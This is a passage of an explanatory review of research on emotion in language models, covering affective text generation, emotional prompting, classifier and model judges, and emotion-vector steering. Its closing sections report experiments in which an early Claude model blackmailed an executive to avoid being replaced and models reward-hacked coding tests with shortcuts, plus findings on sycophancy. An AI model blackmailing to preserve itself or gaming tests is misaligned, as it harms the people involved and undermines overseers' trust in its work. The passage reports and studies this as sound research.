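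Singh, Barkati and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation*, applied the idea to GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on a large body of text. They left its weights alone. Before each new word, their program made small changes to GPT-2's internal record of the preceding text, so as to make words for the requested topic and emotion more likely. A penalty kept the new word probabilities close to the original ones, which protected the grammar. The emotion part of the quantity that the program minimised was

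$$L_{\text{affect}} = -\log \sum_i p_i\, \mathcal{N}(a_i;\, k,\, s^2)$$

where the sum runs over a list of words for that emotion, $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, and $a_i$ is its intensity between 0 and 1 according to human raters. $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve of width $s$ that peaks where the intensity equals $k$, the value that the user sets. In Affect-LM, a higher setting means a larger bonus for every emotional word. Here it favours stronger words, such as "furious" over "irritated".

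Grammar ratings stayed steady as the setting rose, but the emotion did not become easier to recognise. Two graduate students, choosing among positive emotion, anger, sadness and neutral, identified the intended emotion 83% of the time at a setting of 0.4, but only 63% at 0.6 and at 1.0. There were a dozen texts per setting, so the drop may be partly chance. Affect-LM reached 54% at best. With eight emotions to choose from, the students were right 36% of the time at 0.4 and 28% at 1.0, where guessing would give 12.5%. The setting had a statistically significant effect on perceived intensity, at the 5% level, only for sadness, joy and disgust.

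### Words, scales and emojis

Current models write grammatically and accept requests in plain language, but it is uncertain whether they use emotion terms as people do. Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment*, call this match "representation alignment". They studied it for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the tools that people who cannot speak use to hold conversations. These tools are slow, and other people often talk over their users or ignore them. A language model could make the tools faster by turning a few keywords and a chosen emotion into a full sentence.

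The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-3.3 three keywords, such as "finals", "semester" and "math", and one of 18 emotions. They expressed the emotion in four ways:

- as an English word, such as "anxious", which the model was not allowed to use in its sentence
- as VAD levels in words, such as "low valence, high arousal, low dominance"
- as VAD numbers from −5 to +5, such as −1.0, +2.5 and −2.5
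- as an emoji

Both kinds of VAD prompt began with an explanation of the three dimensions, and every prompt included worked examples.

The raters were adults in the United States fluent in English, 108 for GPT-4 and 100 for LLaMA-3. Each saw emotions in only one of the four forms, and those who saw VAD received some training first. For each of ten emotions, they read four sentences, one generated from each form, and picked the best fit without knowing which form each sentence came from. If raters who see the word "anxious" mostly pick the sentence that the model wrote from that word, the model's use of the word matches their understanding of it. Raters picking at random would choose that sentence 25% of the time.

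Raters who saw words picked the sentence generated from words 61.9% of the time with GPT-4 and 57.5% with LLaMA-3. Raters who saw VAD levels in words picked the sentence generated from them 52.0% of the time with GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, *GPT's Devastated (2) and LLaMA's Content (2)* (2025), reports 31.2% for LLaMA-3 on the same measure and 29.7% for GPT-4 with emojis. With both models, raters who saw emojis slightly preferred the sentences generated from VAD levels in words.

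The researchers also used Shannon entropy to measure how much raters agreed. Entropy is 0 when everyone picks the same sentence and grows as their choices spread out.

| Form that raters saw | Entropy, GPT-4 | Entropy, LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion word | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| VAD in words | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| VAD in numbers | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Emoji | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Emotion words worked best with both models. Choudhury and colleagues rank VAD in words a close second, but this holds only for GPT-4, since VAD in words produced the most scattered choices with LLaMA-3.

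In another set of questions, raters saw one sentence with its emotion, in the same form the model had received, and scored it from 1 to 5. With GPT-4, sentences from emotion words conveyed the emotion significantly better than those from VAD numbers (p = 0.002). The sentences from words also sounded more like something raters would say themselves than those from numbers (p = 0.044) or emojis (p = 0.005). With LLaMA-3, VAD in words conveyed the emotion better than VAD in numbers (p = 0.018). However, GPT-4 did relatively poorly with the words "excited" and "proud", and LLaMA-3 with "sad" and "excited".

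The poor result for numbers may arise because the model misuses them or because the raters do not know what to expect from them, and the design cannot fully separate these causes. The two VAD prompts for "grateful" also asked for somewhat different feelings, because their scales conflicted. The study's table gives "grateful" a valence of +2.5 and translates this as "very high", while the numeric prompt defined +2.5 as "moderately positive", with "mild pleasure" as an example.

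Some evidence suggests that models handle emotion categories better than dimensions. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.9 or higher on many scales, but matched them better for categories such as happiness and fear than for valence and arousal. Newer models may have improved on dimensions, but that would not help a user who doesn't know where to set three sliders.

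### Three hard cases

A request for valence −4.0, arousal 0.0 and dominance −4.0 corresponds to "guilty" in the study's table. "Sad" differs only in arousal, at −2.5. Hardly anyone would read the numbers as guilt, because coordinates leave out what a feeling is about. When raters saw the word "guilty", however, they agreed perfectly on which of GPT-4's sentences fitted. If people have no expectation about a set of numbers, no output can meet one, however consistently the model responds to the numbers. An interface with sliders could get around this by showing the nearest emotion words and letting the user choose one as the request.

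A text can also convey the requested emotion by asserting something false. In Singh and colleagues, an angry text about a president's budget calls him "a disaster" at a setting of 0.6 and "a war criminal who wants to destroy our economy" at 1.0. The second version is angrier because it makes a graver accusation, which nothing in the prompt supported. A request for fear on the topic of science produced the claim that the United States had used chemical weapons on its own population since the 1970s and that the evidence was "quite overwhelming". The annotators judged only emotion, intensity and grammar, so a text could score well despite making false claims.

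Current models are less likely to invent a war crime, but asking for an emotion can still lead them to make things up, as when the student from the earlier sections wants a furious letter to the teacher. "You have hated me since September" sounds furious but may be untrue. "I am furious that you gave me this mark without a word of explanation" is just as angry, and is fair if the teacher gave no explanation. The request specifies the emotion but not the reasons for it, so a user who wants a truthful letter has to supply the facts or forbid new ones. Choudhury and colleagues told the models to add only connecting words, but this did not always work. From the keywords "place", "great" and "Korean", one model wrote "This place has great Korean food; it always makes me so happy!" The food is a reasonable guess, but "always" implies earlier visits that the user never mentioned.

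Such an addition matters more when others will take the sentence as the user's own words. For the emotion "anxious" and the keywords about the maths final, the model that received an emoji wrote "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!" It may have interpreted the emoji as relief, since Choudhury and colleagues mention an emoji that different communities read as embarrassment, worry or relief. The sentence expresses the wrong emotion and reports passing an exam that the user may not have taken yet. If a speech device said it aloud, a listener might congratulate the user before they could correct it.

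Models can also omit requested keywords. GPT-4 used all three in 93.6% of its sentences and LLaMA-3 in 78.1%. About 9% of LLaMA-3's sentences contained none.

Asking raters whether a sentence sounds like something "you would say" comes closest to measuring this kind of ownership, but the raters came from the general public and none of the sentences were written on their behalf. Choudhury and colleagues also warn that listeners may start to doubt whether an AAC user's words are really the user's own. Letting users choose from several sentences would return some control to them, but it would also take up time that the model was meant to save.

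### Classifier scores and readers' judgements

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies let an emotion classifier decide whether the output has the requested emotion. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, compared the two on the same texts. They used steering to push a version of LLaMA-3 towards six emotions at increasing strengths, and 190 people rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 7. The classifier gave each emotion a probability between 0 and 1. At the highest strength, the results were as follows:

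| Target emotion | Mean human rating (0–7) | Classifier score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 4.86 | about 0.9–1.0 |
| Fear | 4.80 | about 0.9–1.0 |
| Joy | 3.83 | about 0.9–1.0 |
| Sadness | 3.54 | about 0.6 |
| Anger | 3.10 | about 0.2 |

For disgust, fear and joy, the classifier's scores were near their maximum, but readers saw moderate emotion. Part of the reason is that the classifier scores how likely a label is to be the best fit, while readers judged how strong the emotion was. Text that expresses mild disgust can score 0.95 if disgust is clearly the best label. A developer who reports that score as "95% disgust" overstates the emotion readers will notice.

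For joy, readers' ratings peaked at 4.63 and then fell to 3.83 at the highest strength, where the classifier's score was near its maximum. Someone who tuned the system by the classifier alone could have gone past the strength that readers rated highest. For anger, the classifier largely missed a clear increase in readers' ratings, from 0.91 to 3.10. Mistakes of both kinds are unsurprising, since the classifier was 66% accurate on a test set where guessing would score about 14%.

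A classifier may also respond only to emotional vocabulary. Singh and colleagues found that their automatic scorer gave Affect-LM steadily higher scores as its strength rose, even for text that had degenerated into repeating "hate". The annotators agreed that such text was more intense, but they could also see that the sentences had stopped making sense, which the scorer could not detect.

The overstatement grows when developers use the same classifier to choose the output and to measure success. In an invented example, a model writes 100 texts, and readers would find 30 of them sad. The classifier accepts 80% of the sad texts and 20% of the others, or 24 + 14 = 38 texts. If the developer keeps only these, the measured success rate is 100%, but readers would find only 24 of the 38 (63%) sad. Training a model to raise the score has a similar effect, because it rewards any text that the classifier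 wrongly labels as sad.

Classifiers trained on people's writing may also work poorly on text written by models. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six models write 60,000 short posts conveying ten emotions. Emotion classifiers trained on human posts performed poorly on these, and classifiers trained on the models' posts performed poorly on human ones. He takes this as a sign that models express emotion differently from people. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which told the models not to name the emotion, whereas people writing online often name it.

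Many researchers now ask a large language model to do the scoring. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) calls GPT-4o a dependable and objective proxy for human evaluation. GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with human scores, ranging from 0.57 for sadness to 0.89 for surprise. The two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than GPT-4o agreed with them, at least for joy (0.88 against 0.74) and anger (0.91 against 0.71). Correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. A model that scored every text two points higher than human readers did would correlate perfectly with them but overstate every result.

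Model judges can also make readers seem to agree more than they do. All annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of *GoEmotions* comments, according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). GPT-4o's ratings varied much less than people's in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*.

Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models checked the emotion of passages and were unanimous 85.2% of the time, compared with 62.6% for three people. Yet the models' majority verdict matched the people's in only 58.1% of cases. Half of the passages were ones that models had previously accepted and half were ones they had rejected, so if the check was a simple yes or no, random guessing would have matched about 50%. When the three models were unanimous, the match rose to 65.8%,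 but most of the people still disagreed with all three models on about a third of those passages.

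## Adding emotional wording to the prompt

People also put emotion into requests whose answers should not be emotional. Someone who needs a correct calculation may add "please, my job depends on this" in the hope of a better answer. Researchers can test whether this works by checking the model's answers against an answer key.

### EmotionPrompt and its numbers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) called the technique EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They drew on psychological research into motivation to write eleven additions to an ordinary request. Some mention the stakes ("This is very important to my career"), some express doubt ("You'd better be sure") and some encourage ("Take pride in your work and give it your best"). One only asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1 and has no obvious emotional content.

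They tested the additions on six models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple tasks from a collection called Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the first collection and 115% on the other. Both figures come from picking the best of the eleven additions for each task after seeing the scores. The averages across all six models look different:

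| Tasks and original prompts | No addition | Average of the eleven | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to human experts. The 115% gain is the average of a 17% gain over the human-written prompts and a 213% gain over the machine-written ones, which scored barely above guessing.

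Picking the best of eleven emotional phrases would show a gain even if none of them worked. If chance alone moved each score with a standard deviation of two points, the best phrase would beat the original prompt by about three points on average. The average score is more useful to someone who has to choose a phrase in advance. For Instruction Induction without worked examples, it was a third of a point higher than with the original prompt, and the effect differed between models. Vicuna gained 5.7 points, while GPT-4 lost 1.8 and BLOOM lost 3.7.

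Li and colleagues also reported gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models tend to answer falsely, ChatGPT's share of true answers rose from 75% to 80% on average, and its share of informative answers from 53% to 68%. Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 77% to 82%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%. Vicuna's gain in truthfulness is of little use, since an answer can avoid being false by asserting nothing.

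### Why emotional wording might help

The psychology behind EmotionPrompt is about people, who may work harder when someone's career is at stake. The argument can also do without the assumption that a model cares about anyone's career:

1. Models learned from human text, in which expressions of emotion often go with effort and care.
2. An emotional phrase in the prompt evokes this pattern, so the model continues as careful text would.
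3. Text that follows this pattern is more accurate.

If all three premises hold, adding the phrase should raise accuracy.

The link between emotion and effort is plausible, but text also contains many panicked questions with hasty answers and many furious people who argue badly. Li and colleagues did not measure how often emotion and care occur together, but they did estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to Flan-T5-Large's output when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. Words from the emotional phrases, such as "confidence", "sure" and "success", contributed a lot. This shows that the phrases influenced the output, but not that they made the model more careful, and positive words might affect a judgement about positive reviews for other reasons. Flan-T5-Large also gained the least from the technique of the models tested. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion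 vectors in Claude that respond to emotional text, but this does not show that the model then works more carefully.

Researchers can test the conclusion without knowing the mechanism. If adding the phrase hardly changes accuracy, at least one premise is false for the models tested. For instance, even without the phrase, newer models may already answer exam questions as carefully as they can.

### Fixed emotional sentences on newer models

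*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent tests. It used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks covering school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), medical exam questions (MedQA), reading comprehension (BoolQ), common sense (OpenBookQA) and everyday social situations (SocialIQA). For each question, GPT-4o wrote six sentences of five to eight words, one for each emotion: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. For example, "I feel like crying over this mess" came before a question about saving for a holiday. The sentences had to leave the facts and difficulty of the question unchanged.

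Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The study's detailed results for GSM8K, which add OpenAI's GPT-OSS, give an idea of their size:

| Model | No emotion | Largest gain, in points | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | +0.45 (sadness) | −0.35 (surprise) |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | +0.23 (happiness) | −1.80 (anger) |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | +0.12 (happiness) | −0.38 (anger) |
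| Qwen3 | 93.93% | +0.22 (happiness) | −0.19 (surprise) |

Performance on OpenBookQA tended to fall slightly. The effects varied most on SocialIQA, where the same emotion could improve one model's performance and worsen another's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an emotional sentence interferes more when the question is about people's feelings and intentions.

On MedQA, strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" had only small effects, in no consistent direction. Four graduate students also wrote emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, 219 of which could be scored. Qwen3-14B did about equally well with their sentences and with GPT-4o's, but this comparison could miss a small difference, since two percentage points on 219 questions is only about four answers.

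Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because accuracy can vary that much between runs with the same tone. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 89.8% when it was given the same 570 questions ten times in the same very polite tone. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, but this gap is equivalent to only two of their 50 base questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models in six subject areas and found that the effects of tone largely disappeared when the areas were pooled.

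In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested more extravagant appeals (threats and offers of money) on difficult academic benchmarks and found no meaningful effect on overall performance. The prompts included "If you get this wrong, I will punch you!" and the promise of a trillion-dollar tip, according to Search Engine Journal. Performance on some individual questions changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which ones.

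One experiment did find larger effects. In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, Gozzi and Fallucchi gave five small models language tasks with joyful, fearful, angry or apathetic prompts. Scores averaged 58.1% with joyful prompts, 56.4% with apathetic ones and 53.6% with fearful ones. These averages combine accuracy with a word-overlap score used for one task. Without that task, the lead of joyful prompts over apathetic ones shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.6.

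Much of the drop in scores under fear comes from one model, Llama 3.2, which fell from 72% to 21% on a two-choice task. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably not answering in the format the automatic scorer recognised. The design therefore can't show how joy or fear affects reasoning. Gozzi and Fallucchi also planned to let students use models fine-tuned to sound joyful, angry or fearful, but never ran that experiment with people.

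### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average near zero can conceal useful differences. If fear helps on half the questions and harms on the other half, a program that knew which were which could still use it. Zhao and colleagues built such a program, EmotionRL, which works as follows:

1. For each question in a training set, it queries the language model six times, once with each emotion. It records a reward $r_k$ of 1 if the answer with emotion $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong.
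2. It turns the six rewards into weights that add up to one:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

3. A small neural network, the selector, receives a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning and learns to predict these weights.
4. For a new question, the selector picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight. The program puts the matching sentence before the question and queries the language model once.

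The setting $\tau$, which Zhao and colleagues fixed at 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the emotions that led to a correct answer. (They first subtract the average reward, but this doesn't change the weights.) If the model answers a question correctly only with fear, fear gets a weight of 0.35 and each other emotion gets 0.13. If it is right or wrong with all six, each gets one sixth, and the selector learns nothing from that question about which emotion to prefer. This must happen often on GSM8K, where models get about 95% of the questions right with almost any emotion.

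The language model itself doesn't change. EmotionRL is closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning, despite its name, because the selector learns from a table of results that the researchers compiled beforehand.

They tested it on the five benchmarks with a standard training set, leaving out BIG-Bench Hard, which has none. It did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions on all five, and often better. They call the gains modest but regard them as the clearest evidence that the differences between emotions are more than noise.

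The comparison is too easy to support that reading. The selector was compared with the prompt with no emotion and with the average of the six emotions, which includes the harmful ones. A selector can beat this average by learning to avoid a bad emotion, without distinguishing between questions. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS averaged 93.7% across the six emotions and scored 94.9% with happiness. A selector that always chose happiness would have gained 1.2 points over the average and 0.2 over no emotion.

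A fairer baseline would be the single emotion that did best on the training questions. Another useful control would let the selector choose among six unemotional sentences, such as "Here is the next question." If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from varying the wording rather than from emotion. Meincke and colleagues failed to predict which questions respond to threats or tips, which is another reason for caution, although they didn't train a selector.

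Even if emotional wording does improve benchmark scores, adding it automatically would raise a problem in other uses. A program that inserts "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" into a calm person's message gives the model false information about that person, which could change the model's advice. Benchmarks made up of sums wouldn't reveal this problem, because the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on how the person feels.

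### Encouragement and flattery

Emotional wording can make a model less candid without changing its accuracy. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, measured candour and accuracy in GPT-4o mini. They wrote 17 additions to prompts that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity at different intensities, and had the same model write 415 more. Some of the factual questions included a wrong suggestion from the user. For example, one asked which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and suggested nitrogen instead of hydrogen.

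| Emotion | Change in accuracy, human-written | Change in accuracy, model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | +2.20% | +0.56% |
| Joy | +1.76% | +0.84% |
| Insecurity | 0.00% | +0.03% |
| Anger | −0.10% | −0.10% |

The paper describes every change as smaller than 2%, but its figure for human-written encouragement is slightly larger, a rise from 91% to 93% correct. Scores without emotional wording varied between 89% and 93% across the comparisons, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the apparent advantage of positive emotions may be due to chance.

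To measure sycophancy, Patel and colleagues collected the model's feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without the added emotional wording. GPT-4o mini then judged which of the two responses was more positive. If the wording made no difference, it would pick each half the time. With model-written encouragement, it picked the response to the emotional prompt 73% of the time for mathematics and 61% for poems. With model-written insecurity, it did so 27% of the time for mathematics and 22% for poems.

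They conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy. The results for the human-written prompts don't fit this well, since encouragement made feedback on mathematics and poems less positive (48% and 39%). The measure is also questionable. Praise is sycophantic only when it sacrifices truth or candour, but the judge picks the more positive response without checking whether the praise is deserved. It would therefore count a cheerful comment on a correct proof as sycophantic, but not a grudging comment that missed an error.

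### Stated values and chosen actions

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer because they involve conflicting values. In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions in Value Conflict Scenarios?*, Onen (2026) tested whether emotion affects how models handle these conflicts. The 616 scenarios combine 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and wealth, with 11 areas of life. In one, a fellowship programme director must weigh candidates' track records against the disadvantages some have faced.

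In each scenario, the model rated how strongly it endorsed the value. Separately, it chose among six actions that upheld or violated the value mildly, moderately or strongly. To introduce an emotion, the prompt included a short story and instructions to imagine being the protagonist and answer in that emotional state.

Onen measured how consistent the ratings and actions were with an F1 score. If both answers reject the value in $B$ scenarios and only one does in $O$ scenarios, then

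$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + O}$$

Scenarios in which both answers uphold the value don't count. Without emotion, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.271, which means about five scenarios with a single rejection for every one with a joint rejection. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.263 and DeepSeek-V3 0.217. These scores are low, since random answers would give between 0.17 and 0.26. Emotion changed them as follows:

| Emotion | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
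|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | +0.250 | +0.055 | +0.063 |
| Anger | +0.164 | +0.059 | −0.080 |
| Trust | +0.162 | +0.084 | −0.141 |
| Sadness | +0.121 | −0.021 | −0.104 |
| Joy | +0.087 | +0.077 | −0.188 |
| Fear | +0.070 | +0.017 | −0.087 |

Every emotion made Llama more consistent, and every emotion except disgust made Qwen less consistent. Emotion mainly affected Llama's actions, which became less forceful, while its stated values stayed much the same. Qwen endorsed the values more strongly but chose much the same actions. DeepSeek's stated values and actions both changed a little. A developer who only asked models about their values would therefore have missed most of the effect on Llama.

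Onen looked at individual values only in Llama. The gap between rating and action narrowed for wealth under all six emotions. It also narrowed for social power, most under disgust, and for accepting one's portion in life, most under joy. It widened for loyalty, devoutness and respect for tradition, especially under joy and trust. Each result is based on 11 scenarios, and Onen treats them as exploratory.

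Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about emotion from these shifts. The neutral condition had no story, so even a dull story about waiting for a bus might have produced some of the same shifts. The model also had to pick the action "most aligned" with the value, which is closer to a comprehension question than to a decision about what to do, so when it picked an action that violated the value, it may have misread the options.

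### Emotion that the user really feels

A user may add "this is very important to my career" only to get a more accurate version of the same answer. But if they mean it, they are telling the model about their situation, and the best answer may be different. Li and colleagues describe a case in which people preferred GPT-4's ordinary reply, which used words such as "generally", to its reply to a prompt with an emotional addition, which used "completely" and "will not". The researchers suspect that stressing the question's importance led the model to sound more certain, but a user whose career depended on the answer would need to know where it was uncertain.

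In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, first-person emotional sentences like those a user might write barely affected accuracy on questions with one right answer. The student who failed the exam can probably write "I'm so angry about this" before an algebra problem and get the same solution. That may not hold for models trained to be warm, which make more errors when users express sadness.

Real emotion also changes how people phrase the question itself, so rewriting the whole question may be a more realistic test than putting an emotional sentence in front of a neutral one. Zhao and colleagues rewrote GSM8K problems in an emotional style, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 7.8 points, with the largest drops for surprise. They blame the rewriting, which is plausible, but they had no unemotional rewrite to compare it with.

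*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that take speech as input. They answered equally well whether or not the user's words expressed frustration. A mildly frustrated voice didn't affect the answers either, but no model reported the frustration unless the words expressed it too. Stable accuracy with a frustrated voice therefore doesn't show that a model can detect a user's frustration and still answer well. The voices were synthetic, and each conversation lasted one turn.

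Medical advice is a harder case because a patient's tone can be evidence. "I'm terrified, it has never hurt like this" should change a doctor's assessment, so a model shouldn't ignore all emotion. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used physicians' judgements to separate justified changes in advice from unjustified ones. In one example, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message sounded uncertain, all five models switched from recommending no further medical resources to recommending them. In another, a patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week, and the uncertain version led four of the five models to stop recommending both a visit and further resources. Most physicians gave the same advice for both versions of each message. These are selected examples, and uncertainty is only partly an emotion, but the second patient's hesitant wording could have led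 them to miss an examination that doctors thought they needed.

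## Changing emotion representations inside the model

Steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt affects them only through the words the model reads. Steering requires no emotional prompt or retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

### Computing an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues compiled 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". For each word, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

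The stories covered 100 topics, which keeps an emotion from being tied to a single kind of plot. Sofroniew and colleagues turned the recordings into vectors in three steps:

1. For each emotion $e$, they averaged the activations over its stories, which gives $m_e$.
2. They subtracted $\bar{m}$, the average across all the emotions, so that $v_e = m_e - \bar{m}$. Whatever the stories have in common, such as being short stories, largely cancels out.
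3. They ran the model on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ in which its activations vary there. Such variation must come from something other than emotion, so they removed it from each vector:

$$\hat{v}_e = v_e - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_e \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers, and there are only two emotions. The activations average (1, 4) for sad stories and (5, 0) for joyful ones. The average across emotions is (3, 2), so the vector for sadness is (−2, 2). If neutral text changes only the first number, the last step sets the vector's first number to zero, leaving (0, 2).

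To steer the model, engineers apply the rule from the first section:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Let the current activation $h$ be (4, 1), and suppose that the model scores the next word directly from it. "Fine" scores half the first number, and "awful" scores the second number. If these are the only candidates, steering towards sadness has the following effect:

| Strength α | Activation | Score of "fine" | Score of "awful" | Probability of "awful" |
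|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (4, 2) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 2 | 3 | 73% |
| 3 | (4, 7) | 2 | 7 | 99% |

Without the neutral-text step, a strength of 1 would have produced (2, 3), changing the first number too. If that number represented formality, the output would have become less formal as well as sadder.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and each of a model's many layers processes the activations from the layer before. A change in a middle layer can therefore affect much more than the scores of a few sad words.

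Diallo and colleagues compute their vectors by a similar subtraction, but from about 54,000 comments in *GoEmotions*, sorted into Ekman's six emotions and a neutral class. Neither method uses reports of what anyone felt. Diallo and colleagues' vectors reflect what annotators perceived in the comments, including the annotators' mistakes, while the vectors for Claude reflect what Claude writes when someone asks for an emotion.

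*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* starts from pairs of answers to the same scenario, one neutral and one emotional. Subtracting one answer's activation from the other's removes much of the scenario's content. The researchers then take a puzzling step and subtract from each difference the average difference for that emotion. For sadness, that average is what all the sad answers share, and other methods keep it. The remainder varies between scenarios and averages zero, so its main direction could reflect how the scenarios differ instead of sadness. The resulting vectors did raise emotion scores, so either enough of the emotion survives this step or the paper's description is incomplete.

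### What makes a vector active

Across a large collection of documents, Sofroniew and colleagues found that each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Counting emotional words might give the same result, so they also examined situations that imply an emotion without naming it. The "surprised" vector became more active when a user asked for a review of an attached contract but attached nothing. The "desperate" vector became more active late in a coding session, as the model used up the amount of text it was allowed to process. These are selected examples, but vocabulary alone would not explain them.

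Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a stricter test, changing only the dose in a message from a user who reports taking Tylenol. They measured the activations immediately before the model's reply, whereas the readings in the first section's Tylenol example came from the user's own words. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less so. The difference must therefore come from what the dose means.

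These tests show that the vectors carry information about emotional situations, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether it does.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested preferences. They offered the model pairs from a list of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. From its choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity. Elo scores, familiar from chess, use the Bradley–Terry model with different units:

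$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of the two activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

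Sofroniew and colleagues applied the blissful vector while the model was reading a particular option, and the model's preference for that option shifted, so the result doesn't show that a blissful model likes everything more. The vector may simply have made the activity seem more pleasant, as a cheerful description would. The experiment also measured the model's stated preferences, which may not match how well or how willingly it would do the task.

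In the blackmail experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it.

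In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a commentary on the study, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report that adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the behaviour, because opposite changes would be unlikely to have such opposite results if steering merely disrupted the model.

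Other vectors had less predictable effects. Sofroniew and colleagues report that moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate might count that as an improvement. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, while adding calm reduced it, although both changes might be expected to make a model more composed.

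A similar pattern appeared in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. When its correct solution was too slow, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Exploiting a test in this way is called reward hacking. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of such tasks, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

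Suppressing the "calm" vector led to cheating with obvious outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Tone is therefore a poor check on whether an emotion vector is influencing a model's behavior, and a classifier that scores the emotion in the output would detect nothing unusual in these cases.

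Goldenberg and Gross also list sycophancy among the behaviours the vectors predicted. For a chatbot that comforts people, this may be the most important of these behaviours, because steering the chatbot towards affection could also make it less candid.

### How readers judge steered text

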